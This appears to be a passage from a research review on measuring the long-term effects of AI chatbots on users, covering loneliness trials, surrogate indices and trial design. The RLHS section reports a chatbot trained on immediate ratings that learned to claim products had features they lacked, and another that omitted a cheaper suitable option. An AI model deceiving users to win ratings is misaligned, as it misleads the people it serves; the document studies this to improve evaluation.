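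Comparing an app's users with people on a waiting list doesn't show which part of the app helped. Students who had the app also knew it was meant to make them feel better, which may have influenced their answers. Cachia and colleagues say they can't rule this out. Two of them work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and a third advises it and owns shares. A university deciding whether to offer the app might not mind whether the chatbot or the daily check-in helped, but it would want to know whether the students really felt better. Comparing Flourish with an ordinary diary app would help answer both questions.

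The Flourish and Replika results don't contradict each other. Flourish encourages students to do things with other people, which Replika may not, and students who used Flourish were compared only with students who were given nothing in its place.

The Character.AI survey covered by far the longest period, and its averages are the easiest to misread. Life satisfaction averaged 4.99 out of 7 among the 1,182 people in the first survey and 4.41 among the 439 who returned for the second. People with higher well-being at the start were less likely to return, so the average could have fallen even if nobody had become less satisfied. Heavier users were also less likely to return, so the second survey included fewer of the people of most interest.

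### Why heavy users may fare worse

In the ChatGPT trial, people who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the four weeks lonelier, spent less time with others and were more emotionally dependent on it. The researchers randomly assigned the version and the topic, but not the amount of use, which ranged from 1 minute a day to almost 28. Heavier use may have caused these differences, or lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. Something else, such as losing a job, may also leave people both lonelier and with more time to chat, which statisticians call confounding.

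Confounding can create a link where there is no effect. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 people have recently gone through a breakup, and they score 60 out of 100 for loneliness. The other 800 score 40. Half of the people with a breakup become heavy users of a chatbot, compared with one in eight of the rest, and using it has no effect on anyone's loneliness. The 200 heavy users average 50, and the 800 light users average 42.5. The heavy users are 7.5 points lonelier only because a larger share of them had a breakup.

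Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but this removes only part of the problem. A person's starting score can't account for a breakup that happens in the second week of a study.

In the Character.AI survey, Zhang and colleagues found no detectable direct link between how intensively people used the service at the start and their well-being a year later, after accounting for their initial well-being and later use. Lower well-being was linked to heavier use at the time of the second survey, when both were measured, so people who had become unhappy during the year may have turned to chatbots more. Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI companions replace time with other people. Heavier users did report spending less time with others, but this was also measured at the second survey, so the data also fit the reverse explanation, that people who spend less time with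 others turn to chatbots more.

Heavy use of ChatGPT goes with loneliness, but Ash users who opened the app on more days had slightly better life satisfaction, sleep and relationships after four weeks. Neither correlation shows that use caused the difference. In Ash's case, people who are getting better may find it easier to keep up a routine, and people who feel no benefit may stop using the app.

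A more direct test would randomly ask people to use a chatbot for either five or thirty minutes a day, then compare the two assigned groups regardless of how long each person actually used it. Kirk and colleagues set the same daily schedule for everyone in their four-week trial, so differences in how much people chose to chat have little effect on their comparison of warm and cold models.

### An AI adviser for small businesses

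Otis and colleagues tested an AI adviser for business owners that ran on GPT-4 and answered questions over WhatsApp, usually with three to five practical suggestions. One owner asked how to stop customers from buying coffee on credit and never paying, and another asked how to compete with shops selling the same motorcycle parts. The researchers surveyed owners three times before the trial and four times in the two months or so after the owners received the adviser. They measured outcomes with an index that combined weekly and monthly revenue and profit.

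The comparison group received a standard business guide written for small firms in developing countries. Giving them nothing could have made the AI adviser's advice look more useful than it was, for two reasons. Any help may prompt owners to think about their business, which could raise profits whatever the advice. Owners also reported their own figures, so those given an AI adviser might have exaggerated their success to please the researchers. With the guide, both groups received help and had a similar reason to exaggerate. Earlier research had found that few people read such guides, so Otis and colleagues expected theirs to work much like a placebo. If owners did learn from it, the trial would understate the adviser's benefit compared with no help.

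On average, the adviser had no detectable effect (0.05 SD, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.16). But owners whose businesses had been doing worse than the median before the trial did nearly 10% worse with the adviser than similar owners without it. Those who had been doing better than the median may have gained about 15%, though the interval for that group just includes zero.

Without a comparison group, it would be hard to tell that the AI's advice was holding back struggling business owners. Businesses often rebound after unusually bad months, so these owners might have made more money than before, but less than they would have made without the advice.

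In the 2024 version of the paper, the researchers suggested that the split arose because struggling owners had asked for help with harder problems. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, attributes the split to which suggestions owners chose to act on, since neither the questions nor the advice seemed to account for it. The appendix gives the example of two suggestions of unequal value, cutting prices and renting out new gaming accessories. An owner who chooses to cut prices may lose money even though the advice looked sensible.

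### Paying people to stop

Most of these trials gave people something new to use. Such trials are getting harder to run as fewer people remain who don't already use AI, and researchers can learn little from them about people who have used it for years. Researchers can instead pay existing users to stop for a while and compare them with users who carry on. Economists have done this with social media. In some of those experiments, people who left Facebook for a few weeks spent more time offline with others and felt somewhat better.

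*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) is a small, early study of people going without chatbots. Ten frequent users in South Korea kept diaries while they tried not to use AI models for four days. The study had no comparison group and aimed to learn how the experience felt.

A randomised experiment followed in the summer of 2026. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. They randomly assigned participants to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and used a browser extension to block 36 AI services. The one-day group made the comparison fairer, because everyone in both groups had agreed to give up AI assistants and had some experience of doing it.

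Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the group that stopped for longer, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of loneliness to the 46th. That group also saw more people in person and felt better supported. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD. The researchers found no effect on mood, broader well-being or hours worked.

Some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes or talked ideas over with colleagues when they would normally have asked ChatGPT. Using a chatbot can replace such conversations, a loss few people would think of when they ask it what to cook. But only about 8% described turning to other people in this way, while about 42% said their social lives had changed little or not at all.

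The effect is small and should be interpreted cautiously. Participants knew what they had given up and may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. Those who stopped for two weeks earned $80, while the others earned less than $6. About a fifth of those in the two-week group who finished the study had broken the rules at least once, and 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group. Everyone had agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, so the people who depend on it most are probably missing from the study.

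A more basic limit of such an experiment is that both groups had already used ChatGPT for at least a month, and often much longer. If that use had made them lose friends or weakened their writing, it had done so in both groups, and two weeks without AI would not undo it. The difference between the groups captures only the effects that reverse within the break, along with any temporary trouble from losing a familiar tool. Zhao and colleagues found larger reductions in loneliness among people who had held an account for longer, but not among those who used ChatGPT for more time each day. Long-standing users may have made it a bigger part of their routines, though they also differ from newer users in other ways.

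A break of several months would give lost habits and skills more time to return. It would also cost more, and people who rely on AI at work might refuse any payment a researcher could afford. Offering different people different amounts would at least show how much they must be paid to give up AI for that long, which is one measure of how much they value it.

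## Predicting outcomes months away from early data

A developer choosing between two versions of an assistant can measure something after a few weeks and use it to predict how users will fare months later. Statisticians call an early measure a surrogate when they use it to predict a treatment's effect on a later outcome. In cancer research, for example, tumour size can serve as a surrogate for survival.

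*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early measures into a single prediction, using two incomplete datasets.

| Data | Which version each person had | Early measures | Late outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| New trial | Known | Known | Not yet known |
| Past users | Not needed | Known | Known |

The method has three steps:

1. Researchers use the data on past users to estimate how the early measures predict the late outcome.
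2. They apply the resulting formula to everyone in the new trial. Each person's predicted outcome is their score on the surrogate index.
3. They compare the average index score of people with the new version and people with the old one. The difference is the predicted effect on the late outcome.

Suppose each extra point on a quiz in week 4 goes with 0.6 more points on an exam in month 6, and each extra hour of weekly practice goes with 2 more points. If a new AI tutor raises quiz scores by 5 points but cuts practice by an hour a week, the predicted change in the exam score is 0.6 × 5 − 2 × 1 = 1 point. The weights, 0.6 and 2, come from past data, so nobody has to guess whether the quiz matters more than the practice.

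### Three assumptions

The prediction is right on average if three assumptions hold. In the paper's notation, W is the version a person gets, S the early measures, Y the late outcome and X what researchers knew about the person beforehand. P indicates whether the person is in the trial (E) or the past data (O). The sign ⊥ means "is independent of", and | means "among people with the same".

The first assumption is unconfoundedness:

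W ⊥ (Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1)) | X, P = E.

Y(1) is the outcome a person would have with the new version, and Y(0) is the outcome they would have with the old one. S(1) and S(0) are defined the same way. Which version people get must be unrelated to how they would fare with either, and random assignment ensures this.

The second is surrogacy:

W ⊥ Y | S, X, P = E.

Among people in the trial with the same background and early measures, knowing which version each person had must not help predict their late outcomes. In causal terms, the new version must affect the late outcome only through the early measures.

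The third is comparability:

P ⊥ Y | S, X.

Trial participants must have the same distribution of late outcomes as people in the past data with the same background and early measures. This assumption could fail if the past users had a much weaker assistant, or if they were mostly programmers and the trial recruited schoolchildren.

Surrogacy is usually the hardest assumption to defend. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that it can fail even when the whole effect runs through the early measures, because it also requires that nothing unmeasured influences both those measures and the late outcome. Someone who starts a good job in week 2 may rate their assistant more highly and also be happier six months later. High ratings would then look more beneficial in the past data than they are, and the index would exaggerate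 the benefit of a version that raises ratings. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a variant of the method for such cases.

Researchers can't test surrogacy with the two data sets alone, since neither contains both the version and the late outcome. They need at least one trial that ran long enough to measure the late outcome.

### Nine years of employment from eighteen months of data

Athey and colleagues used such a trial. In the late 1980s, researchers in California randomly assigned welfare recipients either to a program that helped them find work or to a group without it, and followed both groups for nine years. In Riverside, the program raised the average employment rate over those years by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's later results and tried to estimate this figure from the early ones. Their past data came from 13,725 people at three other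 sites.

| Quarters of early data | Effect so far, in percentage points | Nine-year effect predicted by the index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

The program's effect faded, so assuming that the effect of the first six quarters would last would have overestimated the nine-year effect by more than 80%. The index came close because it used data from the other sites on how well early employment predicts later employment. The first six quarters were also a sixth of the nine years being predicted, which made the prediction easier. An index that predicts an exam in month 6 from ratings in week 4 would have no such overlap.

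Athey and colleagues used the complete data to test the assumptions. Among people with the same record over the first quarter, those in the program later did 5.2 points better than those outside it, so surrogacy clearly failed. With six quarters of early data, the gap was 0.4 points and could easily be chance. Comparability failed even with six quarters, since people in Riverside had employment rates about a point lower than people elsewhere with the same early record. If that difference was about the same with and without the program, it would have cancelled out in the comparison, which may be why the prediction was still good.

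The researchers also calculated the range of possible nine-year effects from six quarters of data without assuming surrogacy. It ran from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4, so the index's apparent precision came almost entirely from that assumption.

### An index that leaves out dependence

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that users' well-being after six months depends on two things that researchers could measure in week 4:

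later well-being = 0.5 × satisfaction − 0.8 × dependence.

A new version of the assistant raises both satisfaction and dependence by one unit. The increase in satisfaction raises later well-being by 0.5 and the increase in dependence lowers it by 0.8, so the net change is −0.3.

The developer has measured only satisfaction. If satisfaction and dependence were unrelated among past users, the index gives satisfaction a weight of 0.5 and predicts a gain of 0.5. But the new version harms users through a path that the index doesn't include. When a treatment improves the surrogate but worsens the outcome, statisticians call it the surrogate paradox.

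Data on more past users would not correct the error. If past users who were one unit more satisfied were also b units more dependent, the weight on satisfaction would be 0.5 − 0.8b. With b = 0.25, the index still predicts a gain of 0.3. It would predict the true loss only if b were 1, meaning that satisfaction and dependence were related among past users exactly as they are under the new version.

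Adding dependence to the index solves the problem only if the developer can measure dependence well. Suppose satisfaction and dependence were unrelated among past users, and half of the variation in dependence questionnaire scores is random error. The error weakens the link between these scores and later well-being, so the weight on dependence shrinks from −0.8 to −0.4. The new version still raises the average score by one unit, so the index predicts a gain of 0.1 (0.5 − 0.4) when the true effect is a loss of 0.3 (0.5 − 0.8).

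Athey and colleagues give a similar example from advertising. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked on them were often interested in the product, so clicks predicted purchases. Clickbait attracts clicks from people who aren't interested, so a prediction based on clicks alone would be too high. Including the time people spend on the seller's website would reduce this error, because clickbait increases that time less than it increases clicks.

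### How often early effects mislead online platforms

Companies that run websites and apps routinely use early data to predict outcomes months away. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Its standard case is using a one-week experiment to predict how many people will use a product daily six months later. The paper notes that changes to a chatbot may pose a similar problem.

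Most of the experts thought effects rarely change sign over time. In an analysis of 200 A/B tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of cases. The experts often found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, the early value of the same measure.

The exceptions mostly involved the quality of content, aggressive ways of making money, and pricing. Facebook switched off some of its quality filters, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube made "trashy" videos less prominent, people watched 0.5% less than the comparison group after three weeks, but more after three months.

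This record is only partly reassuring for AI assistants. The platforms mostly predicted later use from earlier use, and people may keep using an assistant that does them no good. Predicting users' unaided skill or friendships from early ratings is harder. Flattery also resembles clickbait more than a routine website change, since it pleases people before they see its effects.

A new version of an assistant also keeps affecting people after the early measurements. If it starts to weaken users' writing in month 3, measurements from week 4 can't reflect that. Sigerson and colleagues note that a permanent change therefore violates the standard surrogacy assumption. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) proposes a method for treatments that continue and reports that it outperformed existing methods in two experiments on the Chinese platform WeChat, each with more than a million users.

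### Students' first hours with tutoring software

Education researchers have a similar problem, because students take state examinations only once a year. In *Effective Evaluation of Online Learning Interventions with Surrogate Measures*, Prihar, Vanacore and colleagues look for early measures that could be used in the rapid A/B tests now common on online learning platforms. A Stanford-led team studied how well a student's first few hours with a program predict their score on a test months later, which corresponds to the first step of the surrogate index.

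In *Predicting Long-Term Student Outcomes from Short-Term EdTech Log Data*, Gao, Leon and colleagues (2024) used records from 739 children in Uganda who played a reading game, 2,644 American students who used MATHia (the current name of Cognitive Tutor), and 428 who used another mathematics program, iReady. From the logs, they calculated up to 26 features of each student's work, such as the share of problems solved, the number of attempts per problem, and the number of answers given within two seconds, which were probably guesses. They then trained three kinds of statistical model to predict the students' test scores and checked the predictions on students whose data had not been used in training.

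Models predicted test scores about as well from two to five hours of records as from the full records, which covered months. The table gives the share of the variation in scores that the best model predicted, where 1 would be perfect prediction.

| Information used | Reading game, Uganda | iReady |
|---|---|---|
| First hours of use (5 and 3 hours) | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Full records | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| Pretest only | 0.40 | 0.66 |
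| First hours and pretest | 0.44 | 0.66 |

For an individual student, the predictions were rough. With iReady, the typical error was 16 points out of 100, compared with 21 points for a forecast that gave everyone the average score. The models did best at the extremes. When they placed a student in the bottom fifth, they were right 77% of the time for the reading game, 70% for MATHia and 57% for iReady. Random guesses would be right 20% of the time.

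After students had used MATHia for two hours, the model identified only 44% of those who went on to fail the state test. When it predicted that a student would fail, it was right 74% of the time. Overall, it classified about 74% of students correctly, but predicting that everyone would pass would have been right for about 64%.

In Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Role of Intelligent Tutors in K-12 Education* (2025), Gao says the goal is to help teachers "intervene at just the right time". Predictions of this quality might help with that, but Gao and colleagues want more testing first, partly because teachers might give up on students who are predicted to fail.

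The study predicted which students would score higher, not which program would raise their scores, so its method isn't enough to choose between two versions of a tutor. A student who solves most problems in the first three hours probably knew more mathematics to begin with, and for iReady, adding the early records to a pretest did not improve the predictions. A new version could raise the share of problems solved by setting easier ones or giving away answers. In the Turkish school trial, an index that treated success in practice as a good sign would have predicted that the plain GPT-4 chatbot would raise exam scores, but the chatbot lowered them.

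### Ratings after simulated consequences

Ratings could be better surrogates if people gave them after seeing the consequences of a reply. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to training. Its method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, is a variant of RLHF in which the rater sees a simulated consequence of the conversation before judging it.

The main setting was an online shop. A customer might want a television with 8K resolution, and can see three televisions but not all of their features. The chatbot knows the features and answers questions, and the customer then buys one or leaves. In ordinary training, the customer judges the service right after that decision. In RLHS, the customer learns whether the purchase has the required feature before judging the service. A larger language model simulated the customer and the consequences, so the training itself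 used no human ratings.

Liang and colleagues scored each decision by how well it served the customer. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something without the required feature scored −1. Any other purchase scored the lowest price of a suitable item divided by the price the customer paid. For example, paying $1,860 for an 8K television when the cheapest suitable one cost $1,438 would score 0.77.

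Two hundred people then did short shopping tasks with one of two chatbots, one trained on immediate judgments and the other on judgments made in hindsight. Participants rated the service before and after they learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and buyers could then return it.

| Average result | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the consequence (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
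| Rating afterwards (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| How well the decision served the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from buyers' decisions to return the item | 64% | 23% |

Based on the immediate ratings, a developer would have had no reason to prefer either chatbot. But one of them had learned to say that products had features they lacked, which often led people to buy the wrong thing.

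Liang and colleagues argue that a person who rates a reply immediately is rating a forecast of its consequences, which the chatbot can influence by raising the person's hopes. A simulated consequence does not depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so raising false hopes does not improve the chatbot's rating, even if the simulation is sometimes inaccurate. A small chatbot trained on consequences simulated by its own model scored an average of 0.12 for serving simulated customers, compared with 0.18 when a larger model simulated the consequences and −0.71 when the chatbot was trained on immediate judgments.

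RLHS rewards a chatbot for honesty only about what the simulation reveals. One chatbot trained this way recommended a $950 dishwasher with adjustable racks and did not mention a $770 one that also had them. The simulated customer learned only about the dishwasher it had bought, so it had no reason to complain.

A shopping task is also an easy case because a product either has a feature or lacks it, and participants found out which within a session of about five minutes. Simulating how advice about a quarrel affects a friendship over six months would require information about the long-term effects that researchers are trying to discover. If a model's simulations wrongly showed flattering advice turning out well, training on them would reward flattery.

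### Asking again after the user has acted

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes BITE, a Chrome extension that has users rate a chatbot's reply during the conversation and again after a related event in their lives. It works with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. When a conversation concerns one of nine topics, such as travel, shopping or homework, a pop-up asks the user to rate the reply for trustworthiness, accuracy, relevance and other qualities. BITE then checks Gmail for a message on the same topic that shares enough words with the conversation, such as a hotel booking after a chat about a trip. When it finds one, it shows the user the original exchange and asks for new ratings. It also asks whether the user will share the browsing history from the time in between, which otherwise stays on their computer.

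Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, 69% of them about homework, and collected second ratings for 71, on average 44 hours after the first. Users changed their trust rating in 40 cases and lowered it in 32 of those. On the five-point scale, trust fell by 0.38 points on average (p = 0.045). Ratings of accuracy, clarity and relevance also fell more often than they rose, but those changes could be due to chance.

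Interviews suggested some reasons. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy ChatGPT had described, and a colleague replied that the policy no longer existed. Another raised a rating after reading several papers on the subject of the conversation.

Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that the study is exploratory. They tested five qualities, which raises the chance of at least one false positive to about 23% if the tests are independent. A related email doesn't prove that the user acted on the advice, and people who know how things turned out may misjudge how good the advice was at the time. BITE missed conversations on phones and followed up only when a suitable email arrived, so the 71 conversations may not be typical.

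The study also can't separate the effect of consequences from the effect of being asked twice. One participant said the repeated questions had made them more critical of flattering replies. In a larger study, researchers could ask a random half of users again after a set delay, whether or not anything had happened, and compare their ratings with those given after an event.

Ratings given two days later are still early compared with an outcome in month 6. A developer could include them in a surrogate index alongside other measures, but would have to test whether they improve its predictions.

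### Validating a surrogate for a chatbot

The experts at the workshop agreed that validating a surrogate requires at least some long experiments. For a chatbot, this means trials that compare two versions, collect the early measures and continue until the late outcome is known. Researchers should record the effect that the index predicts before they look at the late outcome. They can then check whether the prediction was close to the actual effect, and whether the version people received still predicts the outcome among those with the same early measures, as Athey and colleagues did for Riverside. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) describes a successful check of the first kind. The researchers waited 18 months for actual revenue figures and found that, after the first month, the index had given effects indistinguishable from the real ones.

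An index that counted early engagement as a sign of better emotional health would have failed a check against the four-week trial of warm and cold models. It would have predicted a benefit from the warm models, but none appeared.

One or two long trials can expose a bad index, but it takes many to show that one is reliable. If an index predicts the better version in nine trials out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 55% to almost 100%. Sigerson and colleagues add that companies usually stop an experiment early when its results are obviously bad, so the trials that run long are mostly of changes that looked harmless or good. A surrogate for user benefit would be needed mainly to catch the harmful ones.

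Chance can also make a surrogate look better than it is. Suppose a developer randomly splits users into two groups and gives both the same version of the system. If one group happens to contain more cheerful people, it will score higher on both early satisfaction and later well-being. Over many such comparisons, the early and late differences will be correlated even though the groups were treated identically. Researchers can avoid this by randomly splitting each trial's participants in half, then estimating the early effect from one half and the late effect from the other.

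With enough long experiments, a developer could build the index directly from them by comparing how far each past change moved the early measures with how far it moved the late outcome. The experts preferred this to learning from the records of past users. In a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, methods based on such records often gave biased estimates of the long-term effect, sometimes with the wrong sign. But an index learned only from experiments needs at least as many long experiments as it has early measures, and few companies have enough.

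How often a surrogate needs rechecking depends on what has changed, and Sigerson and colleagues give no fixed interval. Most of the experts thought that a surrogate works only for the kind of change it was tested on. An index that correctly predicts the effects of a warmer tone may fail for a new memory feature, so each new kind of change needs its own long trial. A developer should also recheck the index when very different people start using the assistant.

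Rechecking the index is most urgent when the developer starts to optimise for it. One expert gave the example of a company that finds that people active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60. The company then sends everyone a notification every seven days, which raises activity on day 7 but may do nothing for activity on day 60. Similarly, training an assistant on a surrogate for well-being could stop the surrogate from predicting it.

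Even without any of these changes, an index goes out of date as models and habits change. A six-month trial may finish too late to guide the release it tests, but its results can still be used to check the index. A developer that started a six-month trial every three months would get a new check every three months once the first trial finished. If the index failed a check, the developer could stop relying on it for that kind of change before the next release.

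## Designing and running a trial that lasts months

Checking a surrogate takes long trials, and few exist. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) reviewed a repository that held more than 800 papers on AI in school education in October 2025. It found only 20 with strong causal evidence, and much of the research dealt with short-term outcomes. In a trial that lasts months, participants drop out, start using other chatbots or get a new model halfway through. If the effect is as small as in the longest trials so far, the trial also needs thousands of participants.

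### What to assign at random

| Design | What chance decides | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of a model | Which version each user gets | A developer is choosing between versions | No comparison with going without AI |
| Long-term holdout | Who keeps the old version after a release | The developer wants to release a change now | Somebody has to maintain the old version |
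| Encouragement | Who gets reminders, training or payment to use the system | Nobody can withhold access | Very large samples if few people respond |
| Whole schools or firms | Which organisations get the system | People use it together or share what they learn | Many organisations have to take part |
| Staggered rollout | Who gets the system first | Everyone will get it eventually | The comparison ends when the last group starts |

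Developers can compare two versions of a model fairly easily. Users don't need to know which version they have, so their expectations should be about the same in both groups. The four-week trial of warm and cold models used this design.

A developer who doesn't want to delay a release for months can use a holdout, in which most users get the new version and a small random group keeps the old one. Facebook's two-year experiment with its quality filters was similar, except that the small group got the change. If the held-out users miss several releases, the comparison measures the combined effect of those releases. Held-out users should still get safety fixes, so the old version can't stay completely unchanged.

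When everyone already has access to an AI system, researchers can randomise who is encouraged to use it. Gallegos (2026), in *Teaching Econometrics with AI*, registered a trial of a chatbot built for a university econometrics course. All the students could use it, but only a random group would get three emails from the course coordinators suggesting that they try it. The first was due two days before an exam, so it might also remind students to study, and their marks could then rise even if the chatbot was useless. Sending the other students a reminder that mentioned only the ordinary course materials would largely fix this.

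Teaching people how to use AI is another form of encouragement. In *Can AI Enhance Learning?*, Ho and Tan (2025) registered a trial that was due to run from August 2025 to April 2026. Instructors show one group how to use AI for selected concepts, and the other group takes the usual course. Teaching may be more useful to test than simply encouraging use, since Gallegos concludes that learning gains come more from guiding how students use a course assistant than from getting them to use it.

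Researchers assign whole schools or firms when people in the same place would affect each other. A student without the app can borrow a friend's, and a teacher can't easily plan a separate lesson for half the class. RAND assigned whole schools in its trial of Cognitive Tutor.

A staggered rollout gives a fair comparison only if the order is random. Estonia's national programme, AI Leap, began with grades 10 and 11, and Eurydice's *Estonia* (2025) lists vocational schools and new 10th-graders for the following year. Ivo Visak, who runs the programme, told a teachers' newspaper that vocational schools came later partly out of caution and partly because they had only recently introduced four-year courses (Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026)). Vocational students differ in many ways from the students who started first, so comparing the two groups during the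 first year would reveal little about the app's effect.

A lottery among the upper secondary schools would have solved the problem, but Estonia wanted every student to have the same access from the start. A lottery would also have limited how long the trial could measure effects. If half the schools start in September and the rest a year later, researchers can compare students with and without the app for one year. After that, they can only compare students who have had it for different lengths of time.

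### Returning both groups to the same version

During a trial of two versions, users differ both in what the assistant does and in how they have adapted to it. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Focusing on the Long-term*, describe how Google separated the two for advertisements on its search pages. People who keep seeing poor ads learn to ignore ads, and people who see good ones become more willing to click. The method has three periods:

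1. Both groups see the same ads, to check that they behave alike.
2. One group sees a different selection of ads for a long period.
3. Both groups see the same ads again.

A difference in clicks during the last period must come from what users learned earlier, because it can't come from the ads on the page. Google found that the quality of past ads drove these differences, and partly as a result it halved the number of ads on its mobile search pages.

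The same method would work for an assistant. In an invented example, one group uses a flattering version for three months and another uses a plainer one. By the end, the first group accepts 70% of the assistant's factual claims without checking them, and the second accepts 60%. Both groups then use the plainer version, and the figures become 64% and 60%. Of the original 10-point gap, 6 points depended on the version people were using, and 4 points remained as a change in the users themselves.

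Researchers have to measure this soon after the switch, because people start adapting to the new version immediately. In the example, only one group changed versions, and its members may behave oddly for a few days because their assistant suddenly sounds different. Moving both groups to a third version, or testing both without any AI, would make the disruption more equal.

### How many people a trial needs

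Researchers usually want 80% power, which means an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is as large as they suppose. With two equal groups and the usual 5% threshold, the number of people in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²,

where d is the effect in standard deviations. A result becomes significant at 1.96 standard errors from zero, and the extra 0.84 makes it reach that point four times out of five. An effect of 0.2 SD requires 392 people per group. An effect of 0.05 SD, slightly below what the two-year Khanmigo trial found for each year, requires 6,272, because an effect a quarter as large takes 16 times as many people.

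If 30% of participants will leave before the end, the researchers have to divide these numbers by 0.7, which gives 560 and 8,960.

Assigning whole schools costs far more. Students at one school resemble each other, since they share teachers and a neighbourhood. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that lies between schools rather than within them. With m students measured per school, the required sample grows by a factor of

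1 + (m − 1) × ICC.

With 100 students per school and an ICC of 0.15, the factor is 15.85. The table gives the number of people to recruit per group, rounded up to whole schools in the last two rows.

| | Effect of 0.2 SD | Effect of 0.05 SD |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals, nobody leaves | 392 | 6,272 |
| Individuals, 30% leave | 560 | 8,960 |
| Schools of 100, nobody leaves | 6,300 (63 schools) | 99,500 (995 schools) |
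| Schools of 100, 30% leave | 6,400 (64 schools) | 101,700 (1,017 schools) |

Losing 30% of the students in each school barely changes the number of schools a trial needs. With this ICC, 100 students from one school provide about as much information as 6.3 unrelated students, and 70 provide about as much as 6.2. A school can never provide more information than 6.7 unrelated students would, however many students it has. Adding schools is therefore a better use of money than adding students to each school.

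Testing everyone at the start also reduces the number of people a trial needs. If starting scores correlate at 0.7 with final scores, adjusting for them removes 49% of the variation in final scores, and a trial that assigns people individually needs 200 per group instead of 392.

A holdout can be smaller than these figures when the other group is enormous, because nearly all the uncertainty then comes from the held-out users. In that case 7.84/d² held-out users are enough, which for an effect of 0.05 SD is 3,136 people with complete data. A company with millions of users could easily find that many, but persuading them to take a test after six months would be harder.

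Small trials can reliably detect only large effects. Stanford SCALE's *Impact* (2026), a list of research on AI in education, includes a study of an AI tutor that found no average effect across 90 students. A trial with two groups of 45 would have 80% power only for effects of at least 0.59 SD, which is more than most successful school programs achieve. A result like this doesn't rule out a useful benefit or a similar amount of harm.

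### From the effect of an offer to the effect of use

To estimate a system's effect on the people who used it, researchers divide the intention-to-treat effect, which covers everyone offered the system, by the difference the offer made to use:

effect of use = intention-to-treat effect / (share using it with the offer − share using it without).

Suppose 60% of the people offered an assistant use it, 20% of the comparison group use it anyway, and the intention-to-treat effect is 0.08 SD. The effect of use is then 0.08 / (0.60 − 0.20), or 0.20 SD. The interval widens in the same proportion, so an interval of 0.02 to 0.14 for the offer becomes about 0.05 to 0.35 for use.

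This figure applies to the 40% who used the assistant because of the offer. Enthusiasts who would have used it anyway might gain more or less. The calculation assumes that the offer discouraged nobody from using the assistant and affected people only by getting them to use it. If the email making the offer also led students to revise harder, the second assumption would be false, and dividing by a small difference in use would magnify the error.

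The estimate also depends on how the researcher defines a user. If only people with at least ten hours of use count, a benefit to someone with eight hours still raises the intention-to-treat effect, but the denominator excludes that person, so the estimate is too high. Counting anyone who used the system at all avoids this, although the estimate then combines light and heavy use.

Weak encouragement makes a trial impractical. If emails raise use by only 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.2 SD on users becomes an intention-to-treat effect of 0.02 SD. Detecting that takes 39,200 people per group.

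### Threats over several months

**Unequal attrition.** Recruiting more people makes up for lost precision but not for a difference in who leaves. In the trial of the revision tutor Medly, 72% of the students with the tutor took the final test, compared with 67% of the others. To test how much this gap could matter, a researcher can remove 7% of the tutored students' scores, which makes the two shares equal. Removing the highest scores gives a low estimate of the tutor's effect, and removing the lowest gives a high one. If scores follow a bell curve, the reported effect of 0.33 SD becomes a range from roughly 0.19 to 0.47 SD, before allowing for chance. This assumes that having the tutor never made a student less likely to take the test.

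Keeping participants in the study is better than correcting for their absence later. Researchers can pay participants for completing the last measurement, whether or not they still use the assistant, and can get exam results or payroll records without contacting them. If 300 people still miss the last measurement, the team can pick 100 of them at random, make every effort to reach them, and count each answer three times. This works well only if the team reaches nearly all of the 100.

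People in the comparison group may use a chatbot such as ChatGPT. The conversion formula accounts for this only if that chatbot is the system being tested or has the same effect. Suppose a guided tutor raises scores by 0.1 SD compared with no AI, an ordinary chatbot lowers them by 0.1 SD, and everyone in the comparison group uses the ordinary chatbot. The trial would find a difference of 0.2 SD, which is correct for students who would otherwise use that chatbot but twice the benefit for students who would otherwise use no AI. Researchers should record AI use in both groups, with permission, and say which alternative they are comparing the system with. Blocking other AI services for one group changes what the trial measures, and some people will get round the block.

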